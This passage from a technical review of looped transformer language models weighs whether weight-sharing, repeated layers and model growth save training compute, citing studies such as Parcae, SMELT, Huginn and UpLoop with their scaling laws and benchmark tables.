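where h is the current list of numbers, e is the output of the opening layers, A and B are matrices, and R is everything the attention and feed-forward steps add. If A enlarges some part of h by 10% per pass, that part is 21 times as large after 32 passes, even before R adds anything. If A shrinks it by 10%, only 3% remains. In their experiments, the runs that failed had learned an A that enlarges, and the successful ones had an A that shrinks.

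Prairie and colleagues restrict A so that it can only shrink what it carries forward. The restricted model trained successfully at all five learning rates, while the unrestricted model did so only at the lowest. They also normalize e, which prevented sudden jumps in loss late in training, and vary the number of loops from sequence to sequence within a batch.

The term B e feeds the input back in at every pass. Without it, the block would receive only its own previous output, and the original text could fade over successive passes. Re-injecting the input doesn't guarantee success, and the first two attempts to train Huginn failed. In the first, the numbers representing different tokens became nearly identical, so the model made the same prediction everywhere. In the second, the block learned to ignore the results of earlier passes, and 32 passes predicted no better than one. The third attempt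 succeeded with normalization before and after each attention and feed-forward step, a learned matrix that combines the re-injected input with the previous result, and a learning rate ten times lower. Geiping and colleagues saw little difference between normalization methods in small models, so a small trial run may not reveal the problem.

### Looser forms of sharing

Developers can give each pass a few weights of its own. Bae, Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Recursive Transformers*, converted Google's 18-layer Gemma 2B into nine layers that run twice. On each pass, a matrix W multiplies its input x as

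Wx + BAx

where W is the same on both passes and the two thin matrices B and A are specific to one pass. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. A higher rank lets the passes differ more but takes more memory. For a square matrix of width 2,048, B and A together have 6% as many weights as W at rank 64, and half as many at rank 512.

After 60 billion tokens of further training, the rank-512 version averaged 58.4% on seven benchmarks, against 58.6% for the full Gemma model given the same amount of further training. This result is weaker than it looks because the further training, on different text, had lowered the full model's score from 61.7%. The rank-512 version stores 1.60 billion weights outside the token table, compared with 1.99 billion in the full model and 0.99 billion with strict sharing, so the adapters cancel most of the memory saving. The conversion also starts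 from a model trained on 3 trillion tokens, so it shows little about the cost of pretraining.

Mixture-of-Recursions, a design by Bae, Kim and colleagues, revives the Universal Transformer's idea of letting depth vary by token. In one version with up to three passes, a small router scores the tokens before each pass. All of them go through the first pass, two-thirds through the second and one-third through the third. Tokens average two passes instead of three, which cuts the arithmetic in the repeated block by a third. This saving comes from skipping passes, and a model with separate layers could skip layers too. Picking the highest-scoring tokens requires the whole passage, which isn't available when the model is generating text, so the model needs extra training to predict which tokens would qualify.

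Jaggi shares only the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, which hold most of its weights. Each group of four consecutive layers shares one set of experts, but each layer has its own attention weights and router. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, this removed up to 52% of the stored parameters with almost no increase in loss, and training ran up to 23.7% faster. The number of operations per token didn't change.

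In Jaggi's smaller 32-layer model, giving each layer its own router reduced the penalty from sharing only slightly, from 0.121 to 0.116. Giving each layer its own attention weights as well reduced it to 0.058. In ALBERT, by contrast, separate attention weights improved the average score by only 0.1 when the model used the small token table and shared feed-forward weights. These results may not conflict directly, because the two models differ in training task, design and measure of quality, but they leave it unclear which weights a new looped model can safely share.

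## Do looped models match ordinary models at equal training compute?

Published answers conflict mainly because researchers hold different things equal. Extra loops add computation, so to keep training compute equal, researchers must give the looped model fewer stored layers, narrower layers or less training text than the ordinary model.

Four studies compared looped models with ordinary ones, but they held different quantities equal, as the table shows. Prairie and colleagues gave Parcae, their looped model, as many stored parameters as an ordinary transformer. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) kept computation per token equal and gave the looped models fewer stored parameters. *Truncate or Not?* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept total compute equal and let model sizes vary. *SMELT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used mixture-of-experts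 models to match computation, parameters and memory at once.

| Comparison | Total compute | FLOP per token | Stored parameters | Tokens | Attention cache | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcae, equal data | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Looped |
| Parcae, equal compute | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Looped |
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary |
| Xiong and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No | Ordinary, narrowly |
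| *SMELT* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Looped |

Most of these results are compatible because they address different questions. Loops are a good use of compute if a developer can't add parameters, but a poor one otherwise. The results conflict only on how much two loops reduce a dense model's performance.

### More loops at a fixed size

Huginn and Ouro often match much larger ordinary models on benchmarks, but their training compute rises with the number of loops. Huginn, for example, takes as much compute per training token as an ordinary model about nine times its size. Ouro, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, repeats its whole stack of layers. It comes in versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Training the larger version on that many tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP if the stack runs once, and each further loop adds the same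 amount. Running the stack four times would take as much compute as training an ordinary model four times the size on the same text.

In a more controlled test, Prairie and colleagues compared Parcae with ordinary transformers of the same size, trained on the same text. Parcae runs the middle third of its layers eight times on average. In the table, perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Core is an average over a set of benchmarks.

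| Parameters | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, looped | Core, ordinary | Core, looped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 22.4 | 25.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.95 | 11.42 | 25.5 | 28.4 |

The looped model did better than the ordinary model at every size. With 770 million parameters, it nearly matched the Core score of the ordinary model with 1.3 billion, though it closed only about half of the gap in loss.

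Parcae also used more compute. It runs the backward pass, which takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, through only the last half of its loops. If one forward pass through a layer is one unit of compute, each repeated layer takes 8 + 2 × 4 = 16 units per token, for eight forward passes and four backward passes, compared with 3 for an ordinary layer. With a third of its layers repeated, the model uses about 2.4 times as much compute per token as an ordinary model of the same size. Increasing an ordinary model from 770 million to 1.3 billion parameters raises compute per token only 1.7 times.

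In a second experiment, Prairie and colleagues fixed total compute as well as model size, so more loops meant less training text. For a model with 140 million parameters, the best average loop count rose from 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10 at 6.4 × 10¹⁹. They concluded that a developer with a fixed model size should increase loops and data together as training compute (C) grows, with loops proportional to C^0.40 and tokens to C^0.78. With ten times as much compute, the developer would use 2.5 times as many loops and 6 times as many tokens. These factors multiply to more than 10 because the opening and closing layers don't repeat, so doubling the loops less than doubles the compute per token.

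The looped model with the best loop count had a lower loss than the ordinary model. On Core, the ordinary model scored higher at four of the nine budgets, the looped model at four others, and they tied at one. The looped model tended to score higher at the larger budgets for each model size.

This comparison leaves out the strongest competitor, a larger ordinary model. At 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the looped model with 140 million parameters scored 16.2 on Core, the ordinary model of the same size scored 15.0, and an ordinary model with 370 million parameters scored 18.1. The smaller ordinary model had by then processed over 500 tokens per parameter, so more text was helping it little. Looping was a better use of the compute than training on more text, but adding parameters was better still.

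Looping also raises the cost of running a model, and developers usually train small models on that much text to keep that cost low. Schwethelm and colleagues calculated that a model with about 1.1 billion parameters that applies its middle layers eight times needs 6.4 times as many operations per generated token as the unlooped model. Its attention cache is also larger, so an 80-gigabyte chip can hold only 16 conversations of 4,000 tokens each at once, instead of 105. Extra loops at a fixed size therefore make most sense on devices where memory for the weights is the main limit.

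A developer could save training compute by training a model with few loops and running it with many, if the extra loops improved its results. In Parcae models of all four sizes, the benefit of extra loops levelled off near the average number used in training. According to Schwethelm and colleagues, Ouro's developers also reported no gain beyond the depth they had trained. Experiments on small synthetic tasks had suggested that extra loops might help.

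### What one more loop is worth

To measure looping against ordinary models that may store more weights, Schwethelm and colleagues passed every token through 20 layers in all their models. Each model has two opening layers and two closing ones. Between them, the ordinary model has 16 separate layers, while the looped models have a block of eight layers run twice, four run four times or two run eight times. At equal width, the four designs do nearly the same arithmetic per token, so adding loops removes weights without changing the cost. The researchers trained 116 models on six compute budgets, from 4.64 × 10¹⁷ to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and fitted a single law to all of them:

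L = E + A (N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

Here r is the loop count, N_rec the number of parameters in the repeated block, N_once the number in the layers that run once, and D the number of training tokens. The other constants have the same roles as in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The new quantity is φ, the recurrence-equivalence exponent. Running a block r times would be worth as much as having r separate blocks if φ were 1, and the repetitions would add nothing if φ were 0. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

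For example, an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters in 20 layers has 50 million per layer. The version with four loops stores 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 layers, or 400 million parameters (about 410 million with the small matrix that feeds the input back in at each loop). Its repeated four-layer block counts as 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 copies of itself, so the model performs like one with 4 + 1.9 × 4 = 11.6 separate layers, or about 580 million parameters. But the block runs four times, so training the model takes as much compute per token as training the 1-billion-parameter one.

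The same calculation gives the total compute that a looped model needs to match an ordinary one. Under the law, if each model uses its best split between size and data, the ratio of the looped model's compute to the ordinary model's is the number of layers a token passes through in the looped model divided by the number of ordinary layers that model is equivalent to.

| Loop count | Stored layers | Copies the block is worth | Separate layers the model is worth | Compute for the same loss (ordinary = 1) |
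|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.4 | 15.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.9 | 11.6 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 6 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 2.2 |

With four loops, the compute multiplier is therefore about 0.58, which means that looping wastes compute instead of saving it.

The experiment meets most of the conditions for a fair test. Each run had its own learning-rate schedule, which lowered the rate to 10% of its peak by the end. The best learning rate was about the same for looped and ordinary models, so using the same rate for both favored neither. Fitting only the smaller budgets gave an exponent of 0.44, fitting only the larger ones gave 0.49, and adding models with 18 and 24 executed layers gave 0.47. The researchers also trained an ordinary model and a four-loop model at about 20 times the largest budget in the main experiment. The looped model's loss was 0.061 higher, within the range of 0.05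 to 0.08 seen at smaller budgets.

Validation loss might still understate the benefits of looping. When Schwethelm and colleagues refitted the law to the loss on benchmark answers, the exponent was 0.58 for factual questions and 0.71 for reading comprehension. Saunshi and colleagues had earlier found that, at equal compute, looped models do better on reasoning than their higher loss would suggest. Schwethelm and colleagues could neither confirm nor refute this, because their models' results on math word problems and simple reasoning tasks varied too much from run to run. Their largest pair of models did about equally well on the reasoning tasks.

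### Training only the last loops

Huginn and Parcae use truncated backpropagation, which runs the backward pass through only the last few loops. If a forward pass through the repeated block takes one unit of work and a backward pass takes two, a four-loop model that backpropagates through only the last two loops does 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 units of work on that block instead of 12. Schwethelm and colleagues tested this method at their four smaller budgets. It used about 30% less compute per token, and they used the compute saved to train on more text. The loss fell, but φ also fell, from 0.45 to 0.38.

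Each loop had become less useful, probably because the early loops no longer received an accurate training signal. The lower loss came from the extra text and from wider models. According to the refitted laws, a four-loop model with full training needs about 1.7 times as much compute to match an ordinary model. Truncation reduces this to about 1.4 times, roughly what a two-loop model needs with full training.

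Xiong and colleagues studied this choice much more thoroughly, varying the number of loops and the number of trained loops separately in nearly 600 runs. By their law, a developer who has settled on eight loops should train only the last two, which saves 34% of the compute. A developer who can choose both numbers does better with fewer loops, all trained. Four loops with all four trained take 4 + 2 × 4 = 12 units of compute, the same as eight loops with two trained (8 + 2 × 2). When the researchers trained both versions on 17.2 billion tokens, the four-loop model had the lower loss at all five sizes. Its lead shrank from 0.028 at 60 million parameters to 0.009 at 1 billion, so the advantage may be small in much larger models.

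This result also matters for Prairie and colleagues' rule, because they always trained half of the loops. Xiong and colleagues found that when every loop is trained and the model size is fixed, the best loop count for very large budgets grows only as C^0.24, and the number of tokens as C^0.76. Ten times as much compute then requires 1.7 times as many loops, compared with 2.5 times under Prairie and colleagues' rule. Both groups recommend using most of any extra compute to train on more data.

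Hyperconnections, which change how information passes between loops, helped more than truncation. They carry two parallel versions of each token's list of numbers from loop to loop and mix them using a few learned weights. In Schwethelm and colleagues' tests, they raised φ from 0.45 to 0.65, which would make the 410-million-parameter model in the example equivalent to one with about 690 million parameters instead of 580 million. At some budgets, the two-loop version matched or beat the ordinary model. However, the ordinary model had no hyperconnections and might also have improved with them, though the researchers expect that effect to be modest.

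### How much do two loops cost?

Xiong and colleagues replaced r^φ with a factor that depends on both the number of loops, T, and the number of trained loops, B:

g(T, B) = exp[c (1 − T^(−p) B^(−q))]

The fitted values are c = 1.11, p = 0.24 and q = 1.02. Unlike r^φ, which grows without limit, g levels off at about 3, so no number of loops makes a block worth much more than three separate copies. The researchers chose this shape partly because a fixed set of weights can store a limited amount of information, however often the model applies it. It also predicted results at loop counts left out of the fit better than a power law did.

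With two fully trained loops, g is 1.91, so the repeated block is worth nearly as much as two separate copies. Schwethelm and colleagues' exponent gives only 1.38. The estimates are closer at eight loops, at 2.8 and 2.6 respectively.

In Xiong and colleagues' models, the repeated block holds about half of the stored parameters. With g at 1.91, meaning that two loops are worth 1.91 copies of the block, a looped model needs only 3% more compute than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. If two loops were worth 1.38 copies, the same layout would need about 27% more.

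Xiong and colleagues' direct comparison supports the lower figure. Their two-loop model with 344 million parameters used 8% more compute than an ordinary model with 471 million and reached a loss of 2.36, against 2.37 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model was the compute-optimal size for its budget of 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At almost the same budget, Schwethelm and colleagues trained each of their best models three times and got average losses of 2.340 with two loops and 2.311 without looping. That gap is far larger than the variation between their runs, so the shape of their fitted curve can't be the only reason the two studies disagree.

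The two teams used the same general architecture and nearly the same training recipe, so their disagreement is harder to explain. Depth may account for part of it. Schwethelm and colleagues pass each token through 20 layers in both looped and ordinary models. In Xiong and colleagues' main experiments, looping increases the number of layers executed. Their 240-million-parameter model, for example, has 12 layers but executes 18 when it runs the middle block twice. *SMELT* suggests that this extra depth matters, because the best ordinary model in its tests had 12 layers while the best looped one executed 18. If looped models generally work best at greater depth, comparing both kinds at the same depth would underrate them.

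Neither study found that looping saves training compute in an otherwise standard dense model when the model can be any size. Under Xiong and colleagues' scaling law, the best looped setting is two fully trained loops, but not looping is still better. They estimate that two loops require about a quarter fewer parameters than no looping, but a few percent more compute.

### Restoring the lost weights with experts

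Looping a dense model reduces its number of weights, and restoring them would increase its computation. A looped mixture-of-experts model can avoid this increase by storing more experts while still using only a few per token. *SMELT* uses this property to test whether looped models do worse because of the repetition itself or because they have fewer weights.

The recipe runs the middle half of the layers twice. In one example, the ordinary model has 12 layers of width 1,280. Each layer has 192 experts and sends every token to eight of them. The looped version executes 18 layers, which would raise the computation by half at the same width, so it uses narrower layers of width 1,056. Computation per layer grows roughly with the square of the width, so each narrower layer needs about 68% as much, and 18 of them need about as much as the original 12.

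Narrower layers also make each expert about a third smaller. The researchers therefore raise the number of experts from 192 to 288, which brings the total back to 3.89 billion parameters, compared with 3.87 billion in the ordinary model. Each token still uses eight experts, so the additional ones add almost no computation. The researchers also adjust the attention heads to keep the cache about the same size. The looped model uses 2.9% more FLOP per token, which the reported savings take into account.

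*SMELT* compares looped and ordinary models at four sizes, up to 54 billion stored parameters, and four levels of sparsity (the share of stored parameters that a token doesn't use, adjusted for the compute used by attention). The looped models had lower loss at every size and sparsity. The researchers then fitted separate scaling laws to the two designs and calculated how much compute looping saves to reach the same loss. The brackets give 95% intervals.

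| Compute used by the looped model | 85% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 97% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 10.0% [1–22] | 7.8% [3–15] | 6.8% [4–14] |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18.0% [8–28] | 15.8% [10–25] | 14.7% [8–25] |

The savings of 6.8% to 18.0% correspond to compute multipliers of 1.07 to 1.22. The intervals are wide, though they all exclude zero.

The learning-rate schedules don't seem to explain the looped model's advantage. The researchers branched six shorter runs off each long run and let the learning rate decay fully in each, so they compared finished models. Adding depth without sharing layers didn't produce the gain either. The ordinary model's loss rose from 1.945 with 12 layers to 1.954 with 18 separate layers, while the looped model that executed 18 layers reached 1.926.

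Using more than two loops did not help, because each additional pass forces the layers to be narrower. Three loops gave a loss of 1.939 and four gave 1.936. These tests used one run per setting at a single model size, so the best number of loops could differ in larger models. Gao and colleagues also found two loops best, although they matched training time instead of FLOP.

The looped models outscored ordinary models on benchmarks by more than their lower loss would predict. They scored higher on Core in 83 of 96 pairs, and the estimated compute saving was largest on computer code, at 20.4%. They also benefited more from examples in the prompt. Their average lead across 16 tasks was 0.9 percentage points with no examples and 1.9 with one.

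Measurements inside the models suggest a reason for this. Attention often concentrates on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. In a bracket-matching task, the most important attention head put 60% of its attention on the first token in the first pass and 2% in the second, while the share on the example answers rose from 24% to 85%. The researchers do not treat this shift as proof of what causes the gain.

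Other mixture-of-experts studies that *SMELT* summarizes fit the idea that lost weights are the main problem. Lee and colleagues matched computation and cache but not stored parameters, and their looped models had a higher loss than ordinary mixture-of-experts models. LoopMoE matched computation and stored parameters, and its looped models beat ordinary ones on eight of nine benchmarks at 3 billion parameters and on all nine at 9 billion. Lee and colleagues also looped the whole stack of layers instead of just the middle, so stored parameters may not be the only reason for the difference.

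*SMELT*, a paper partly from ByteDance, used an internal text dataset, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the same data. It also didn't match training time between looped and ordinary models. A looped model runs more layers one after another, and a chip may process narrow layers less efficiently, so a 15% saving in FLOP could be smaller in chip-hours.

The result also assumes a fixed limit on stored parameters. A developer with spare memory could add experts to the ordinary model instead of looping it. In the same tests, raising the ordinary model's sparsity from 85% to 95% roughly tripled its stored parameters without changing the computation per token. This lowered the loss by 0.071, compared with 0.019 from looping.

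## Do growth and looping together save more, and do the savings rise with scale?

Growing a model in depth and looping it can both start with copying the model's middle layers. In growth, the copies' weights normally diverge during training. If the developer ties the weights together instead, the result is a looped model with an extra pass through those layers. Raising the loop count during training is therefore a form of growth that adds no stored parameters.

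A model with two opening layers, three middle layers and three closing layers executes 11 layers if it runs the middle layers twice, and 17 after growing to four passes. With tied weights it stores eight layers throughout, while with separate weights it stores 11 before growth and 17 afterwards. Both versions do the same arithmetic per token.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, directly compared growth with separate weights and growth with tied weights (looping). On fresh text, separate weights saved more compute, so adding looping to growth saves memory but loses some of the compute saving. They also claim that the saving from growth rises with the training budget, which would make growth most valuable in the largest runs.

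### One change at a time

Besides growth and weight sharing, the experiment tests what the researchers call a boundary operator. Before each pass through the middle layers, and again before the closing layers, the model computes

h_new = Norm(h) + αe

where h is the current list of numbers for a token, e is the output of the opening layers, Norm rescales the list to a standard size, and α is a fixed weight. Looped models already use similar steps to keep repeated passes stable. Chen and colleagues also put the operator into an ordinary model with no loops, where it adds almost no computation.

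They trained each design at budgets from about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay, starting weights, tokens per parameter and timing of growth separately for each design. Using the standard model's settings for the other designs raised their losses by 0.007 to 0.013. But using the same learning rate for every model size hurt the standard model most, which made the savings from looping and growth look larger than they were.

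The grown models went from two passes to four, which worked better than going to three, six or eight. The best time to grow was between half and four-fifths of the way through training.

The table gives compute multipliers relative to the standard model. Some of the figures for tied weights follow from published ratios between designs.

| Design | Middle passes | Boundary operator | Multiplier at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOP |
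|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper ordinary model | 2, separate weights | No | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator alone | 1 | Yes | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Fixed loop | 2, tied weights | Yes | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Fixed depth, separate weights | 2, separate weights | Yes | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Tied growth | 2 to 4, tied weights | Yes | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Untied growth | 2 to 4, separate weights | Yes | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Most of the 1.36 for tied growth comes from the boundary operator, which gives 1.25 in a model that neither loops nor grows. Adding a fixed second pass with tied weights raises that only to 1.26. This agrees with the earlier compute-matched tests, in which looping a dense model saved no training compute.

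The 1.55 multiplier for untied growth can be split similarly, into 1.08 from the deeper shape, about 1.24 from the boundary operator and 1.16 from growth itself. A multiplier of 1.16 is a saving of 14%, much less than the 35% in the largest stacking test. The gap could be because the stacked models quadrupled their depth, whereas these grow by about half, or because the stacking runs never finished their learning-rate schedules.

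Growth gives about the same improvement without the operator, as Chen and colleagues found when they compared a grown plain transformer with one of fixed depth. Both parts of the operator contribute to its benefit, however. Near 10²⁰ FLOP, removing either the normalization or the re-injected input cut the multiplier of the fixed-depth model with separate weights from 1.34 to between 1.17 and 1.19.

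### A better constant or a better exponent

For models trained at their best size for each budget, loss follows the curve

L = E + A · C^(−γ)

where C is training compute, E the unavoidable loss, A a constant and γ the scaling exponent. A new method can lower A, which shifts the whole curve down, or raise γ, which makes the curve steeper.

Suppose a method lowers A by 5% and leaves γ at 0.1095, the value that Chen and colleagues fitted for the standard model on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb with more educational text. To reach the same reducible loss (the part above E), the standard model would need (1/0.95)^(1/0.1095) ≈ 1.6 times as much compute. This multiplier doesn't depend on C, so it is the same at every scale.

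Untied growth had a fitted exponent of 0.1146. Ten times as much compute then cuts the reducible loss by 23.2%, against 22.3% for the standard model. The difference looks trivial, but it recurs with every tenfold increase. Setting the two reducible losses equal and solving for compute gives a multiplier proportional to

C^(1 − 0.1095/0.1146) ≈ C^0.0445

and so each tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier by about 11%. The table compares a method that improves only the constant with one that has the higher exponent, when both have a multiplier of 1.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

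| Training compute (FLOP) | Better constant | Better exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 10²² | 1.60 | 1.96 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.60 | 2.67 |

By this test, growth and the boundary operator each improved the exponent, while untied weights and the deeper shape improved only the constant. Untied growth was more compute-efficient than tied growth by a factor of 1.16 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.14 at 10²⁰, so tying reduced compute efficiency by about the same proportion at both budgets.

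This is a strong claim, because researchers have generally expected changes in architecture to affect only the constant. It rests on a small difference, and the gap on ordinary FineWeb was similar, with exponents of 0.1113 and 0.1168. Chen and colleagues give a standard error below 0.001 for each slope, but that treats E as known, when they estimated it from the standard model and used the same value for every design. Any forecast beyond 10²⁰ FLOP depends on E, but the rise in the multiplier from 1.30 to 1.55 doesn't, because it comes from comparing measured losses.

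### From 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP

To test the forecast, Chen and colleagues trained one much larger grown model. It started with 5 billion parameters, ended with 7.4 billion and used 1.23 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the largest budget in the fitted series. Its loss was 0.03 below the prediction, and it scored 0.387 on the Core benchmarks, against a forecast of 0.384.

If the reducible loss at that budget is around 0.7, as the published FineWeb losses suggest, an error of 0.03 corresponds to very roughly 40% more compute. The fitted laws predict that the multiplier rises by only about 12% between 10²⁰ FLOP and this run, so the test is too coarse to confirm the rise, although the error is in the grown model's favor.

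It also lacks a control, because nobody trained a standard model with 1.23 × 10²¹ FLOP. Chen and colleagues therefore got their multiplier of 1.8 for this budget by comparing two extrapolated curves. If the estimate of E was slightly too high, that would have made the grown model beat its forecast, and a standard model would probably have beaten its forecast too.

The laws project a multiplier of 2.7 (a 63% saving) at 10²⁵ FLOP, which Chen and colleagues describe as the budget of a modern pretraining run. That budget is about 8,100 times the compute of the 7.4-billion-parameter run, a gap of nearly four orders of magnitude, while the fitted series covers only two orders of magnitude. Extending the measured rise on FineWeb at a constant rate gives a multiplier of about 2.4 instead (a 58% saving). If the advantage stopped widening at 10²⁰ FLOP, the multiplier would stay near 1.6 (a 38% saving).

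The savings may also be smaller in longer training runs. The best ratio in these experiments was 5 tokens per parameter for the standard model and 7 to 8 for the grown ones, far below what developers now use for small models. In the longest stacking test, the percentage saved fell as training went on.

The paper's 7.4-billion-parameter model matched the estimated Core score of OpenAI's GPT-3 13B, from 2020, with roughly 20 times less compute. Chen and colleagues call this comparison indicative rather than controlled, because the two models used different training data and the GPT-3 score comes from a separate evaluation. Growth and the boundary operator account for only a factor of 1.8 when measured by loss, or 2.5 to 3.5 when measured by projected Core scores. The remaining factor of 5 to 10 must come from other changes since 2020, such as better data and optimizers.

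### Why depth might change the slope

Chen and colleagues explain the result by computational depth, their term for the number of layers that meaningfully affect a prediction. Compute-optimal models get deeper as budgets rise. If a larger share of the layers is idle in a deeper model, or idle early in training, the share of compute wasted on them rises too. The boundary operator would reduce the waste from idle layers in deeper models, and growth would reduce the waste from layers that are idle early in training.

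They looked for idle layers by decoding a prediction after every layer and noting where it came close to the model's final prediction. At 10²⁰ FLOP, this happened at layer 20 in the deeper ordinary model, layer 24 in the same model with the boundary operator, and layer 36 in the grown model. The grown model has more layers (36 against 24 at the largest size in the series), so its higher figure mainly shows that it uses the extra layers.

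Better evidence comes from cases where the advantage doesn't rise with scale. In wider models with depth fixed at 11 layers, the boundary operator still helped, but by a constant factor, as the explanation predicts. The advantage also stopped rising in models that used the standard design's settings and in models with twice the usual depth for their width. The second result is harder to reconcile with the explanation.

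The experiments also showed that Muon beat Adam by a smaller factor as models grew in width and depth together. Wen and colleagues similarly found that the gains from new optimizers shrank with model size.

### Looping on repeated text

Tying weights has a clearer benefit when text is scarce. Chen and colleagues trained for ten passes over only 100 million tokens. A model trained on the same text this many times starts to overfit, meaning it memorizes that text and gets worse at predicting new text. Larger models overfit sooner. The usual remedy is stronger weight decay, which must be retuned for each model size.

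Adding loops worked better than adding parameters. The best loop count rose from about one at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest. With the boundary operator and the best weight decay for each size, models without loops reached a loss of 3.40 using 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Looped models reached the same loss with 2.2 times less compute and no retuning of weight decay.

This is probably because overfitting depends on how many weights a model stores rather than how often it runs them. The best weight decay rose with the number of stored layers but hardly changed with the number of loops. Using separate layers instead of repeated ones added the same depth but brought no such benefit.

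This test was extreme because the models had 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and even the smallest was trained on less than one distinct token per parameter. With 250 million tokens repeated four times, the best loop count stayed between one and two, as it did on fresh text. The 2.2 figure also applies at the lowest loss the unlooped models reached, where extra compute probably helped them least. Looping may become a way to save compute when developers run short of text, but it probably won't help a developer who repeats a large dataset a few times.

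### Shallow stages that pay for later loops

*UpLoop* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines growth and looping differently. It grows an ordinary model from a shallow start, then uses the compute saved to loop the model's middle layers. The looped model ends up with as many parameters as an ordinary one, and trains on the same text with the same total FLOP.

The ordinary model has 16 layers. UpLoop starts with four layers and stacks them to make eight. It then makes 16 by keeping the first two and last two layers and using three copies of the four between them. In the final stage, the middle four layers run twice, so each token passes through 20 layers.

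| Stage | Share of training tokens | Layers stored | Layers executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 13.4% | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 21.3% | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 55.7% | 16 | 20 |

The budget balances because the first stage saves 12 layers per token and the second saves 8, while the last adds 4. Weighted by each stage's share of tokens, the layers saved (12 × 9.7 + 8 × 13.4) equal the layers added (4 × 55.7), apart from rounding.

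Liang and colleagues trained models of 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 100 tokens per parameter. At the largest size, UpLoop reached a loss of 2.40, compared with 2.43 for the ordinary model. Both finished the same learning-rate schedule, and UpLoop used settings chosen for the ordinary model, which if anything favors the ordinary one. But each result comes from a single run, and once trained, UpLoop needs about 1.2 times as many operations per token as the ordinary model.

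Loss improved by 0.034, 0.039 and 0.035 at the three sizes. Judging by how fast the ordinary models' loss fell as size and text increased together, each improvement corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.3, with no clear trend over a twelvefold range of compute. The lack of a trend doesn't count against the exponent claim, because all three models have 16 layers and differ only in width. Chen and colleagues found a constant gain from their boundary operator under the same restriction.

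Liang and colleagues trained several alternatives at the smallest model size to separate the effects of growth and looping. For LIDAS, the middle-growth method from Kapl and colleagues, they used the saved compute to train on more text.

| Model | Layers stored / executed | Tokens | FLOP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 / 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.777 |
| Looped from the start | 16 / 20 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.759 |
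| Deeper ordinary | 20 / 20 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 2.761 |
| Growth alone (LIDAS) | 16 / 16 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.751 |
| UpLoop | 16 / 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.743 |

Growth alone provides 0.026 of the 0.034 improvement, or about three-quarters. Looping adds at most the remaining 0.008, since the two growth schedules also differ and may account for some of it. The comparison does not include a model that grows to 20 separate layers on the same budget. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such a model would do better still, though it would have more weights to store.

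### Two tasks and 2.6 points

The benchmark results look more impressive than the change in loss. At 1.3 billion parameters, the average score over 22 tasks rose from 22.99 to 27.52. More than half of that gain comes from two closely related tasks. In both, the model sees five variables with their values and has to give the value of one. The variables are written in mathematical notation in one task and in computer code in the other.

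| Task | Ordinary | UpLoop | Contribution to the 22-task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable assignment, mathematics | 58.1 | 91.1 | 1.5 |
| Variable assignment, code | 66.6 | 91.2 | 1.1 |
| Other 20 tasks, mean | 19.1 | 21.2 | 1.9 |

Together the two tasks contribute 2.6 of the 4.5 points. The other 20 tasks still improved by 2.1 points on average, but unevenly. Scores on closed-book questions, which test stored knowledge, fell by about one point, while scores on math word problems and questions about a supplied conversation rose.

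The gain in variable assignment seems to involve the second pass. Liang and colleagues blocked attention from the question to the correct value in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. When they did this during the second pass, accuracy was 14.5 points lower than when they blocked attention to an unrelated value. Blocking it during the first pass made no difference. Growth may also contribute, because LIDAS models without loops had already improved on a group of tasks that includes these two. Liang and colleagues compare UpLoop with growth alone only on loss, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from growth and how much from looping.

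UpLoop also did better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. After fine-tuning on the GSM8K training problems, the ordinary model solved 8.7% of the test problems and UpLoop solved 12.1%, although UpLoop used more compute for the fine-tuning.

### Outside evidence

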